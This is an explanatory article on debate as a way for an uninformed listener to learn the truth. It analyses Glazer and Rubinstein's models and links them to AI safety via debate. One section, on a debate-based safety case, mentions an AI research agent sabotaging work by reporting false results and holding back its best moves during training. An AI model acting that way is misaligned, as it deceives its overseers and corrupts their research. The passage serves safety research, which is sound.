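# Simultaneous debate: how a listener can learn the truth from opposed advocates who argue at the same time

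## What a simultaneous debate is and how a rule can draw out the truth

In a simultaneous debate, two or more parties who know the facts try to persuade someone who doesn't know them and has to make a decision. The parties want different decisions, and each presents some evidence without seeing what the others will present. The decision-maker then picks a winner by a rule that everyone knew beforehand. Economists study how to design this rule so that the right side wins as often as possible when every party argues as cleverly as it can. Computer scientists have since taken up the same problem, partly because some of them hope to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) by having AI systems argue with each other.

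*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) sets out the basic model. In an invented example, a hospital buyer must choose between two scanners. Three laboratories have each tested both machines and reported which is better, and the buyer wants the scanner that most of them prefer. The buyer has not seen the reports. The two sales representatives have read all three, and each wants the sale whatever the reports conclude. The buyer has time to read one report from each representative.

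The buyer is the *listener*, the uninformed party who hears the arguments and picks the outcome. The listener is usually called the "judge" in papers on AI and the "principal" in papers on computer science. Each representative is a *debater*, an informed party who wants one fixed outcome whatever the facts. Each laboratory's verdict is an *aspect*, a single fact that supports one side or the other. The *state* is the full list of which side each aspect supports. An *argument* is a disclosure that a given aspect supports the speaker's side, and the listener can verify it.

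Under that last definition, a representative can present a real report or withhold it, but cannot forge one, and in this model cannot present a report that favours the rival either. Glazer and Rubinstein also limit how much the debaters may show. Without this limit there would be no problem to solve, since the listener could ask one side to prove that most aspects favour it and decide accordingly.

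A *persuasion rule* assigns a winner to each combination of arguments. The listener announces the rule before anyone speaks and makes a binding promise to apply it, even if the arguments suggest that the losing side is right. Economists call this promise *commitment*.

In a simultaneous debate, each debater chooses what to reveal without seeing the other's choice. In a *sequential debate*, the second debater hears the first argument before answering, as a defence lawyer hears the prosecutor. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had language models argue simultaneously because of earlier evidence that taking turns can bias a judge towards whoever speaks second.

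### Zero-sum games, mixed strategies and value

A debate between two sides is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. When neither side can see the other's move, the best move may depend on a guess about the rival, who is guessing too. Karlin and Peres (2015) introduce the standard solution to this problem in *Game Theory, Alive* with a game about hidden coins. The hider puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. The chooser points to a hand and keeps whatever is in it. A predictable chooser gets nothing, because the hider uses the other hand.

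Suppose the chooser points left with probability *x* and right with probability 1 − *x*. If the hider has put one coin in the left hand, the chooser wins *x* coins on average. If the hider has put two coins in the right hand, the chooser wins 2(1 − *x*) on average. The first amount rises with *x* and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at *x* = 2/3. The chooser then wins 2/3 of a coin on average, whatever the hider does. The hider can likewise limit the average loss to 2/3 of a coin, wherever the chooser points, by using the left hand with probability 2/3.

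A player who chooses at random with fixed probabilities, as the chooser does, is using a *mixed strategy*. The *value* of the game is 2/3 of a coin. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a value, meaning that the most one side can guarantee itself equals the least the other can hold it to.

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so a debater's value is the highest chance of winning they can guarantee, choosing at random if necessary. Suppose side 1 can show A or B, and side 2 can show C or D. Under the rule, A beats C but loses to D, and B beats D but loses to C. Neither side has an argument that always wins, so each does best to choose by tossing a coin. This gives each side a value of 1/2.

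We measure how good a persuasion rule is by its *error*, the probability that the wrong side wins when all debaters play as well as they can. To calculate it, we find the value of the game to the side that ought to lose in each state, then average these values, weighting each state by its probability. Glazer and Rubinstein instead report a sum, the expected number of mistakes across all states. If the states are equally likely, dividing that sum by the number of states gives the error.

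### Three aspects and one argument each

In the scanner example, each of the three laboratories favours side 1 or side 2, so there are eight possible states, which the buyer considers equally likely. A debater who has nothing to reveal loses the debate.

Suppose first that the buyer takes arguments at face value. In two of the eight states, the laboratories all agree, so one representative has nothing to show and the buyer chooses correctly. In the other six, each representative produces a report favouring their own scanner, and the buyer tosses a coin. On average, the buyer chooses wrongly in three of those six states, so the error is 3/8.

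That is worse than holding no debate, because a buyer who picked one report at random and followed it would err with probability 1/4. Picking two at random, and tossing a coin if they disagree, also gives 1/4. The debate does worse because the representatives choose what the buyer sees. Each hands over a favourable report if there is one, so the buyer sees the same balanced pair whether two of the reports favour side 1 or only one does.

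Suppose the buyer arranges the laboratories on a circle, so that 2 comes after 1, 3 comes after 2, and 1 comes after 3. Any order will do. The buyer announces that side 1 wins if side 2's report comes from the laboratory right after the one side 1's report comes from, and that otherwise side 2 wins. This works like rock, paper, scissors, except that the two sides can never choose the same item. Laboratory 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1.

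| Aspects for side 1 | Aspects for side 2 | Side 1 shows | Side 2 shows | Winner under the circular rule | Chance of a mistake at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | any | nothing | Side 1 (correct) | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Side 1 (correct) | 1/2 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Side 1 (correct) | 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Side 1 (correct) | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1 | 3 | Side 2 (correct) | 1/2 |
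| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 | Side 2 (correct) | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | Side 2 (correct) | 1/2 |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | nothing | any | Side 2 (correct) | 0 |

In the state where aspects 1 and 2 favour side 1 and aspect 3 favours side 2, side 2 has only one report and must show it. Side 1 would lose by showing report 1, because the laboratory after 1 is 2 and not 3, but it wins by showing report 2. The other five split states work the same way: the minority has one report, and one of the majority's two reports always beats it. Although both sides move at once, the majority knows which report the minority will show, because it is the one the majority lacks. The majority's value is therefore 1 in every state, and the error is zero.

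All of the improvement comes from the majority's freedom to choose. If a representative with two reports ignored the rule and showed one at random, half the time it would be the losing report, and the error would return to 3/8. The rule sets a task that is easier for whoever has more reports to choose from, so the buyer learns from how freely a debater could choose as well as from what the debater said.

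The buyer learns every verdict, including the one that nobody disclosed, because each pair of reports appears in only one of the six split states. Suppose side 1 shows report 2 and side 2 shows report 3. If side 2 had also held report 1, it would have shown that report instead and won. So laboratory 1 must favour side 1.

This also means that the buyer loses nothing by committing to this rule, because after hearing the reports, the buyer wants to choose the side it favours. Commitment could matter more under other rules, where the listener might want to overturn the announced result after hearing the arguments. Glazer and Rubinstein later studied a single speaker in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), and proved that every optimal rule in that setting is still optimal for the listener after hearing the speaker.

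Glazer and Rubinstein set the three-aspect case aside as uninteresting because a simpler format also solves it. The listener asks one debater for two arguments, and that debater wins only by producing them. Setting the case aside is reasonable if one is looking for hard cases. With five aspects, neither format gets every state right, so it matters which does better. But the idea behind the circle also applies to much larger disputes. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, use arbitrary preferences among arguments to measure which side has more evidence available.

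### Why AI researchers took up debate

Developers can train an AI system by having people judge its behaviour, which works as long as people recognise good behaviour when they see it. If the system knows more than they do, its answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to find. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second, equally capable system to find it. The two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Training rewards each system for winning this zero-sum game.

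The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as something to test in each setting. One of their examples shows why it might be true. Alice, one of the two debaters, states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number, which is more than the judge can count. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and Bob, her opponent, points to that half. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether one number is prime.

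They also ran a small experiment in which computer programs debated which digit a handwritten image showed, and another program judged. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the six pixels the debaters revealed. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so these were arguments in the sense defined above. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. This rose to 74.4% when one debater argued for the true digit and the other tried to produce any wrong answer. When the liar had to name a false digit in advance, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The 88.9% figure appears first in the paper, but it is not quite comparable with 59.4%, because the judge then had to choose between two digits instead of ten.

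The classifier had been trained on random pixels and did not adjust for who had chosen the ones it was shown. Debate still helped it, whereas the buyer of scanners who also took the evidence at face value did worse with a debate than without one. A likely reason is that some pixels reveal far more than others, so an honest debater can choose revealing ones, while the three laboratory reports all carry the same weight.

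The debaters in this experiment took turns, and the second to move had an advantage. With no digit named in advance, the honest side won 81.5% of the six-pixel games when it went second and 67.4% when it went first. Irving and colleagues suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy, since both sides would then be in the same position, but warned that the game might be noisier and harder to learn.

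*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows what people now hope debate can do. It outlines a "safety case", a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the setting is an AI company that uses an AI agent for research, and the danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for instance by reporting false results. Training by debate is supposed to make the agent's answers correct in all but a small fraction of cases. Continued training during use keeps that fraction small, and the company arranges the work so that a few wrong answers cannot do great harm.

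Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make this argument convincingly. It assumes that the agent does not hold back its best moves during training, and that human judges are reliable enough on the questions that reach them. It also needs a form of debate that defeats "obfuscated arguments", which contain a flaw that neither debater can find in a reasonable time.

Theorists have since made progress on obfuscated arguments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format in which Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob either disputes one of them or shows that her case is too fragile. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that exactly 50 do, her case would fail if a single paper were bad, so Bob can show it is too fragile and she loses. If she says that two thirds do when there is actually no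 majority, at least a quarter of the papers she cites must fail to support her. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of exposing her by picking one at random, and repeating the debate raises the odds. For this class of sturdy claims, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The proof takes the human judge's answers to the smallest questions as given.

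## Five aspects and one argument each: the Glazer and Rubinstein model

The buyer who used the circular rule always chose the right scanner when there were three laboratories, but with five, no rule can prevent every mistake if each representative may show only one report. Glazer and Rubinstein built their model around the case with five, the simplest that could make their point.

The five aspects are numbered 1 to 5, and each supports side 1 or side 2. The right side is the one that at least three aspects support. As Glazer and Rubinstein explain in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later note on the same model, each aspect is equally likely to support either side, independently of the others. There are therefore 32 equally likely states. In two of them all five aspects support the same side, in ten they split four to one, and in twenty they split three to two.

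A debater "holds" an aspect if it supports that debater's side. As before, each debater shows one aspect it holds, and a debater who holds none loses. The two can never show the same aspect, so there are 20 possible pairs of arguments. A persuasion rule assigns a winner to each pair, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rules.

Glazer and Rubinstein think it is realistic to limit each debater to one argument when making an argument takes more than a short statement, as in a court case, where the parties have to bring witnesses.

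### Why the state changes the moves

The listener's task belongs to *mechanism design*, the branch of economics that looks for good rules when the people who will follow them know things that the designer doesn't. In an ordinary problem of this kind, the state determines what people want. At an auction, for example, anyone can make any bid, but someone who values a painting at £1,000 will bid differently from someone who values it at £100, so the seller learns about the bidders from their bids.

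Side 1 wants to win in all 32 states, but the moves available to it depend on the state. If aspects 1, 2 and 5 favor side 1, it has three possible moves and side 2 has two. If aspect 5 favored side 2 instead, side 1 would have two moves and side 2 would have three. The debaters therefore play a different game in each of these two states, even though the announced rule is the same.

Suppose instead that debaters could claim that any aspect supported them, truly or falsely. They would then play the same game in every state, so side 1 would win with the same probability, *p*, in every state. Side 1 should win in 16 states and lose in the other 16, so the expected number of mistakes would be 16(1 − *p*) + 16*p* = 16 under any rule. The listener would be wrong half the time, as often as if they had ignored the debate and tossed a coin.

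So everything the listener learns comes from the ban on false arguments. *Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002) makes a related point about debates in general, that evidence gives a statement an intrinsic meaning, which then interacts with the listener's interpretation. But the ban doesn't always have to be complete. Glazer and Rubinstein mention a 1995 model by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi in which debaters can send messages as well as bring evidence to refute each other. In that model, even if debaters can prove only a little, that is enough for the listener to believe one party unless someone refutes its claim.

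Blanchenay (2010), in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates*, a set of slides for a reading group, asks whether the model could be returned to the ordinary framework by giving debaters an infinitely bad payoff for making a false argument. Each debater would then have the same moves in every state, and the payoffs would vary with the state instead. The model can legitimately be written this way, but the problem still isn't an ordinary one, because the penalty depends on which argument a debater uses, while preferences usually concern only the outcome.

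The distinction matters in practice because mechanism designers normally rely on the *revelation principle*, which lets them consider only mechanisms where people report everything they know and have no reason to lie. Heckett and Conitzer point out that the principle can fail when the state restricts what people can do. Finding the best mechanism then tends to be computationally hard.

### The circle of five

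Glazer and Rubinstein's rule again puts the aspects on a circle, so that 1 comes after 5. Side 2 wins if the aspect it shows is next to the one side 1 shows, in either direction. Otherwise side 1 wins. Each argument therefore beats two of the four possible opposing arguments and loses to the other two.

| What side 1 holds | Number of states | Who should win | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Side 2 | Side 1 has nothing to show and loses |
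| One aspect | 5 | Side 2 | Side 2 shows a neighbour of it and wins |
| Two aspects that are not neighbours | 5 | Side 2 | Side 2 shows the aspect between them and wins |
| Two neighbours | 5 | Side 2 | Each side wins half the time |
| Three in a row | 5 | Side 1 | Side 1 shows the middle one and wins |
| Three that are not in a row | 5 | Side 1 | Each side wins half the time |
| Four aspects | 5 | Side 1 | Side 1 shows one whose neighbours it also holds and wins |
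| All five | 1 | Side 1 | Side 2 has nothing to show and loses |

The right side is certain to win in 22 states. In the other ten, each side wins with probability 1/2. Suppose side 1 holds aspects 1, 2 and 4, and so should win. The table shows the winner for each pair of arguments.

| | Side 2 shows 3 | Side 2 shows 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 shows 1** | Side 1 | Side 2 |
| **Side 1 shows 2** | Side 2 | Side 1 |
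| **Side 1 shows 4** | Side 2 | Side 2 |

Aspect 4 is useless to side 1, because both of its neighbours belong to side 2. Side 1 therefore has to choose between aspects 1 and 2, and the better choice depends on what side 2 does. Side 1's best strategy is to toss a coin between 1 and 2, and side 2's is to toss a coin between 3 and 5. The value to each side is 1/2.

Now suppose that side 1 holds only aspects 1 and 2, and so ought to lose.

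| | Side 2 shows 3 | Side 2 shows 4 | Side 2 shows 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 shows 1** | Side 1 | Side 1 | Side 2 |
| **Side 1 shows 2** | Side 2 | Side 1 | Side 1 |

This time side 2 holds aspect 4, but has no use for it either, since showing it always loses. Without that column, the debaters play the same game as before, again by tossing coins. The two states differ only in aspect 4, which neither side would ever show, so the listener hears the same things in both, even though the correct verdicts are opposite.

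The ten lotteries form five such pairs, and each pair adds one expected mistake, so the total error is 5 in 32, or about 16%.

A listener who took the arguments at face value would do far worse. Both sides can make an argument in 30 of the 32 states, so the listener would toss a coin in those states and expect to make 15 mistakes, an error rate of about 47%. A listener who inspected two aspects at random without a debate, and tossed a coin if they favored different sides, would expect to make 10. Taking a debate at face value is again worse than having no debate, but the circular rule leads to half as many mistakes as random inspection.

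As with three laboratories, the listener has no reason to break the promise to follow the rule. Any pair of arguments that comes from one of the lotteries is equally likely to have come from either of two states with opposite right answers, so it favors neither side. In all the other states, the rule chooses the right side.

### Whether another rule does better

Glazer and Rubinstein state that any simultaneous debate must produce at least five mistakes, and Blanchenay repeats this figure, which is slightly too high. Glazer and Rubinstein's method of proof is sound, but they make a small error in the final sum. Correcting it leads to a better rule.

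The method is to count how many opposing arguments each argument beats. Each side has five arguments, and each argument can be paired with four of the other side's, which makes 20 possible pairs. Each pair has one winner, so the ten counts add up to 20.

If one argument beats all four others, a debater who holds it always wins. They win even in the state where they hold no other aspect and in the four states where they hold just one other, so the rule makes at least five certain mistakes. A rule with fewer than five mistakes therefore has no argument that beats more than three others.

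The next 20 states split three to two. If one of the majority's arguments beats both of the minority's, the majority is certain to win. If one of the minority's arguments beats all three of the majority's, the minority is certain to win, and the listener makes a mistake. In every other case, each side wins half the time. The minority can win at least half the time by tossing a coin between its two arguments, because whichever argument the majority shows, at least one of them beats it. The majority can also win at least half the time, because for each minority argument it has one that beats it, and it can toss a coin between those two.

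If all 20 states were lotteries, they would produce ten mistakes. Each state in which the majority is certain to win saves half a mistake, and each state in which the minority is certain to win costs an extra half. What an argument can save depends on how many others it beats:

- An argument that beats one opponent, or none, saves nothing, because the other side always has at least two arguments to choose from.
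- An argument that beats two opponents makes its holder certain to win one of the 20 states as the majority, the one where the other side holds exactly those two. It saves half a mistake.
- An argument that beats three opponents makes its holder certain to win three states as the majority, because there are three ways for the other side to hold two of those three aspects. It also wins one state for a minority, when the other side holds all three. It saves one and a half mistakes and costs a half, so the net saving is one.

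Sometimes two arguments secure the same state, which makes the total saving smaller. This never happens under the circular rule. Each of the ten arguments beats two opponents and saves half a mistake, so the total number of mistakes falls from ten to five.

The slip concerns arguments that beat three opponents. When the minority is certain to win a state, the published sum adds a whole mistake without subtracting the half already counted. Each of these states then counts as one and a half mistakes, and an argument that beats three opponents appears to save only half a mistake. If that were right, ten arguments could save at most five mistakes, so five would be the minimum.

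In the corrected sum, an argument's first win doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, while its second and third wins each reduce it by half. If every argument beats at least one other, ten of the 20 wins are first wins. The other ten prevent at most five mistakes, so no rule of this kind does better than the circle. But if one argument beats nothing, only nine wins are first wins, and the other eleven could prevent five and a half mistakes, leaving four and a half.

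The following rule achieves this by making aspect 1 worthless to side 1.

| Side 1 shows | Side 2 wins if it shows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Anything |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 or 4 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 2 |

Side 1 is certain to win wrongly in two states. If it holds only aspects 2 and 3, it shows 2, and side 2 lacks aspect 3, the only one that could beat it. If it holds only 4 and 5, it shows 4, and side 2 lacks aspect 5, the only one that could beat it. Each side wins with probability 1/2 in five more states, those where side 1 holds {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4}, {1, 2, 4} or {1, 3, 5}. The right side is certain to win in the remaining 25. The total is 2 + 5 × 1/2 = 4.5 mistakes in 32 states, an error rate of about 14%.

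Making two or more arguments worthless to the same side doesn't bring the total below five. Suppose, for example, that side 1 can't win with either aspect 1 or aspect 2. Side 2's arguments 3, 4 and 5 then each beat both of them, so all three secure the same state, the one in which side 1 holds only aspects 1 and 2. This overlap cancels the gain, so the total is still at least five.

If each side has a worthless argument, the two must concern the same aspect, because otherwise both could be raised in the same debate and one of them would have to win. When the other four aspects split two to two, this aspect decides who ought to win but has no effect on the result. The other four can split evenly in six ways, and each leads to one mistake, so the total is at least six. The minimum for rules that always name a definite winner is therefore four and a half.

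The correction doesn't affect Glazer and Rubinstein's ranking of debate formats, since they find a minimum of four mistakes with one speaker and three when the debaters take turns. But the count assumes that each argument either beats another or loses to it. Heckett and Conitzer also allow rules that give each side a probability of winning for each pair of arguments, and neither version of the proof shows whether such a rule could lead to fewer mistakes.

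### Conceding, knowledge and weights

Debaters may show only aspects that support them, so they can't concede a point even when the concession would be true. Glazer and Rubinstein show that allowing concessions could remove every mistake if side 2 hears side 1 before replying. If side 1 shows an aspect, side 2 can win only by replying with one of the next two on the circle. If side 1 concedes an aspect, side 2 can win only by replying with the one just before it or one of the two after it.

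In the state where side 1 holds 1, 2 and 4, which led to a lottery under the circular rule, side 1 now concedes aspect 5. Side 2 then has to show 4, 1 or 2, and it holds none of them. Aspect 4 had been no use to side 1 as an argument, but by holding it, side 1 now denies side 2 a possible reply. Any three aspects on a circle of five are either three in a row or arranged like these, so side 1 can always win when it holds a majority. When side 1 holds two aspects or fewer, side 2 always has a reply.

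Glazer and Rubinstein also give a simpler error-free debate. Side 1 names three aspects without proving anything, and side 2 wins only by showing that one of them favors side 2. This takes two moves and one piece of evidence. They exclude this debate because they want to study how arguments and counterarguments relate, which is reasonable for a model but gives a listener who wants the right answer little reason to avoid it.

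The assumption that debaters know the whole state is less demanding than it sounds. Every aspect supports one side or the other, so a debater who knows every aspect it holds also knows what its rival holds. The assumption fails when a debater has missed some of its own evidence. Suppose side 1 holds aspects 1, 2 and 3 but hasn't discovered that it holds 2. Showing 2 would have guaranteed a win, but side 1 can now show only 1, which loses to 5, or 3, which loses to 4. Side 2 holds both 4 and 5, so the outcome becomes an even lottery.

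The aspects also carry equal weight, so the right answer depends only on how many support each side. Unequal weights can make the listener's job easier. If one laboratory were reliable enough to outweigh the other four together, the buyer could always choose correctly by siding with whichever representative produced that laboratory's report. This method doesn't work with equal weights, so the listener needs another way to tell which side has more aspects in its favor.

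The model also gives all mistakes equal weight, and Glazer and Rubinstein have doubts about this. Choosing side 2 when all five aspects support side 1 seems worse than choosing it when only three do, but the model counts each as one mistake. This objection has little force for the circular rule or the rule with 4.5 mistakes, because all their mistakes occur when the aspects split three to two. But a listener who takes arguments at face value makes five of the 15 expected mistakes when four of the five aspects support the losing side.

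## The same five aspects argued by one speaker or in turn

The hospital buyer has time to read two reports, and could ask one representative for both or let one report first and the other reply. Glazer and Rubinstein found that, with five aspects, the best one-speaker rule makes four mistakes in 32 states and the best sequential rule makes three. They put the minimum for a simultaneous debate at five, but correcting the error in their sum lowers it to four and a half.

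### One speaker with two arguments

Suppose only side 1 speaks and shows two of the aspects it holds. The persuasion rule is then a list of the pairs that win. If every pair wins, side 1 wins in all ten states where it holds exactly two aspects, so the listener makes ten mistakes.

The listener makes fewer mistakes by accepting only certain pairs of aspects. If the listener puts the five aspects in a line and lets side 1 win only by showing two neighbours (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5), five mistakes remain. Side 1 wins wrongly in the four states where it holds one of those pairs and nothing else, and it loses wrongly when it holds only 1, 3 and 5, because no two of those are neighbours.

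The best rule splits the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and side 1 wins if both its arguments come from the same group. Any three aspects include at least two from the same group, so side 1 never loses when it deserves to win. It wins wrongly in four of the 32 states, those where the only aspects in its favor are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}, so the error is 12.5%.

No other list causes fewer than four mistakes. Each listed pair causes one, in the state where side 1 holds only those two aspects, so a list with fewer than four mistakes can contain at most three pairs. Side 1 holds exactly three aspects in ten states, and each pair is available in three of them. Three pairs therefore cover at most nine of the ten, which leaves at least one state where side 1 should win but can't. The total is then at least four mistakes, and shorter lists cause more.

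### Arguing in turn

In a sequential debate, the rule must specify which of side 2's replies beat each of side 1's opening arguments. This is Glazer and Rubinstein's optimal rule, with an added column for what side 1 needs to be safe.

| Side 1 shows | Side 2 wins only by replying with | Side 1 is sure to win if it holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 | 2, 3 and 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
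| 4 | 2 or 5 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 1, 4 and 5 |

Side 1 wins when it holds an aspect together with every reply that would beat it, because side 2 then has no winning reply to make. The rule goes wrong in three states:

- Side 1 holds only 1 and 2. It shows 1 and wins, though it should lose.
- Side 1 holds only 3 and 4. It shows 3 and wins, though it should lose.
- Side 1 holds 1, 3 and 5. Side 2 can beat argument 1 with aspect 2, and arguments 3 and 5 with aspect 4, so side 1 loses though it should win.

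The error is 3/32, or about 9%.

A lone speaker can prove only two aspects. In the sequential debate, the listener can become sure of three after seeing only one. If side 1 shows aspect 2 and side 2 fails to reply with 3 or 5, then side 1 must hold 3 and 5 as well, because side 2 would have used either if it could. Side 1 therefore has a majority.

If the table stays the same but both sides argue at once, this rule makes five mistakes, counting a lottery as half a mistake. For example, side 1 should lose when it holds aspects 2 and 3. Side 2 can beat aspect 2 with aspect 5 and aspect 3 with aspect 4, but it has to guess which one side 1 will argue, so each side wins half the time. If side 2 hears the argument first, it always picks the right reply. The same thing happens when side 1 holds {1, 3}, {1, 5}, {2, 5} or {4, 5}, so taking turns removes five half-mistakes. It also turns the lottery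 when side 1 holds {1, 3, 5} into a whole mistake, so the total falls from five to three.

Taking turns does not in itself reduce the listener's mistakes, because hearing the other side first helps side 2 whether or not it deserves to win. Under the circular rule from the simultaneous debate, side 2 deserves to win five of the ten lotteries. If it replies after hearing side 1, it wins all ten, including the five it should lose, so the total stays at five mistakes. Blanchenay suggests that a sequential debate makes it easier for the debater with the right answer to "corner" the opponent, but this is true only if the listener also changes the rule so that side 2 deserves to win most of the contests that would have been lotteries.

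Three mistakes is the minimum for a sequential debate. The last column of the table lists the set of aspects that makes each of side 1's five arguments safe. An argument that no reply beats would be safe by itself and would cause at least five mistakes. Each safe set of two aspects causes one mistake but covers three of the ten states where side 1 holds exactly three aspects. A safe set of three causes no mistake but covers only one of those states. With no sets of two, the rule covers at most five of the ten states, so it makes at least five mistakes. With one set of two, it covers at most seven states, so it makes at least four mistakes, including the one caused by the set itself. With two such sets, it covers at most nine states and makes at least three mistakes. Three or more such sets cause at least three mistakes by themselves.

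The listener can partly choose which side benefits from the mistakes. If aspect 4 no longer beats argument 5, side 1 correctly wins when it holds 1, 3 and 5, but it also wins wrongly when it holds only 1 and 5. There are still three mistakes, but they now all favour side 1. Glazer and Rubinstein also considered a hybrid in which side 1's opening argument determines who speaks next, and the minimum was again three mistakes.

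### The Debate Consistency principle

If one argument beats another, it seems natural that it should win whichever comes first. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *Debate Consistency principle*. In their later note, the principle is that for any two arguments, exactly one is a winning reply to the other.

The optimal rule breaks this principle. Side 1 wins if it shows aspect 1 and side 2 replies with aspect 3, and also if the two aspects are swapped, so neither argument is a good reply to the other. Blanchenay points out that the opposite happens with aspects 4 and 5, where whichever comes second wins.

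Every other optimal rule violates the principle too. Five aspects form ten pairs, and each pair needs a winning reply in one direction, so a consistent rule needs ten winning replies. A rule with only three mistakes can have at most eight. It has eight if it has two safe sets of two, which contain one reply each, and three safe sets of three, which contain two each. If it has three safe sets of two, it has only seven.

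Requiring consistency leads to more mistakes, and the best consistent rule makes five. One such rule arranges the aspects in a circle, and an argument about one aspect loses to an argument about either of the next two. Side 1 then wins only if it holds three aspects in a row, so it wrongly loses in the five states where it holds exactly three aspects, not all in a row.

Glazer and Rubinstein suspected that people already judge replies in this order-dependent way, and they put invented debates to students at Tel Aviv University. In one, the student argues that education has improved in most of the world's capitals, and an opponent proves that it has got worse in Bangkok. The student can prove that it has improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but has time to present only one. Of 38 students, 50% chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam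 instead, 78% of another 62 students chose Brussels.

This might only mean that people expect nearby cities to have similar schools. So another question used two television channels, which an expert had compared separately for each weekday. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the student can answer with Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students chose Wednesday's. In a question from the later note, an opponent praises a band by pointing to the musician on the far left. About 66% of students preferred to reply that the second musician from the left was terrible, rather than the fourth.

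These were small surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein say that the idea needs more experiments. The students also chose what to say, so their answers don't show whether listeners would have found Wednesday more convincing. At most, the answers support the general claim that the strength of a reply depends on what it answers. They don't show that people follow anything like the optimal rule, which doesn't always favour the closest reply. Under that rule, side 2 can beat argument 4 with aspect 2, but not with aspect 3, which is closer to 4.

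Glazer and Rubinstein connect the results to the philosopher Paul Grice's work on how people mean more than they literally say. If a host says that some of the guests have left, we infer that others are still there. Grice explained such inferences by assuming that speakers cooperate with their listeners. That assumption makes little sense in a debate, where the speaker may be trying to mislead, so inferences there need another basis.

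The persuasion rule can give meaning to the choice of counterargument. If everyone expects a reply to Tuesday to be about Wednesday, a speaker who replies with Thursday is in effect admitting that Wednesday's report favours the other side. Under the optimal rule, side 2 likewise admits that it doesn't hold aspect 2 if it answers argument 1 with aspect 3. Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar idea in a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty, where a speaker has several equally informative signals and can show only one. The listener does best to put the signals in an order and treat whichever one the speaker shows as an admission that all the earlier ones were unfavourable.

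### If the listener makes no binding promise

So far the listener has promised to apply the three-mistake rule. Suppose instead that the listener hears both arguments and then chooses whichever side seems more likely to be right. The listener can still end up applying the rule, because it is part of an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own.

In this equilibrium, side 1 shows the lowest-numbered argument that side 2 has no way to beat, or simply its lowest-numbered argument if side 2 can beat them all. Side 2 gives its lowest-numbered winning reply, or its lowest-numbered argument if it has no winning reply. The listener works backwards from what they show:

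- After 1 and then 3, four states are possible, and side 1 should win in three of them.
- After 1 and then 2, five states are possible, and side 1 should win in only one.
- After 3 and then 1, three states are possible, and side 1 should win in two.

In each case the listener wants to do what the rule requires. The rule gives the wrong answer in three states, but the listener can't tell them apart from more numerous states where the opposite answer is correct.

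But the same game has another equilibrium, which Glazer and Rubinstein call particularly natural. Side 1 shows the lowest-numbered aspect it holds. Side 2 replies with the next aspect it holds after that one, or with its lowest-numbered aspect if it holds none after it. The listener assumes that a side doesn't hold any aspect it skipped, counts the aspects that this reveals for each side, and chooses the side with more, or side 1 if there is a tie.

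This leads to seven mistakes, an error of about 22%. Four of them come from debates where side 1 shows aspect 1 and side 2 replies with aspect 2. The listener then knows of one aspect for each side and nothing about the other three, so either choice is equally likely to be right. Side 1 can win even when the other four aspects all support side 2. So a listener who doesn't need a binding promise may still need to announce the rule, because otherwise the debaters could settle into the worse equilibrium.

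### Rules that people could state in everyday words

Nobody runs debates by a rule like the one in the table. Glazer and Rubinstein think this is because real rules have to be easy to put into words, using distinctions that people already make. For the five cities, the obvious distinction is between the Far East (Bangkok and Manila) and everywhere else. The best sequential rule that uses only those two groups requires side 2 to answer each city with a different city from the same group.

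This rule makes seven mistakes. Side 1 wrongly wins when it holds only Bangkok and Manila. It wrongly loses in the six states where it holds one Far Eastern city and two of the other three cities, because side 2 then has a reply from each group.

A listener restricted to these categories does much better with one speaker than with a debate in turn. The optimal one-speaker rule needs only two groups, so the listener can ask for two cities from the Far East or two from elsewhere and make just four mistakes.

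The later note tries other vocabularies for sequential debates, where the five aspects are facts about five people.

| What the rule can refer to | How side 2 wins under a best rule | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands next to whom in a line | Reply with a neighbour of the person side 1 chose | 5 |
| Two couples and a single person | Reply with that person's partner; side 1 also loses if it opens with the single person | 6 |
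| Two groups, of three and two | Reply with someone from the same group | 7 |
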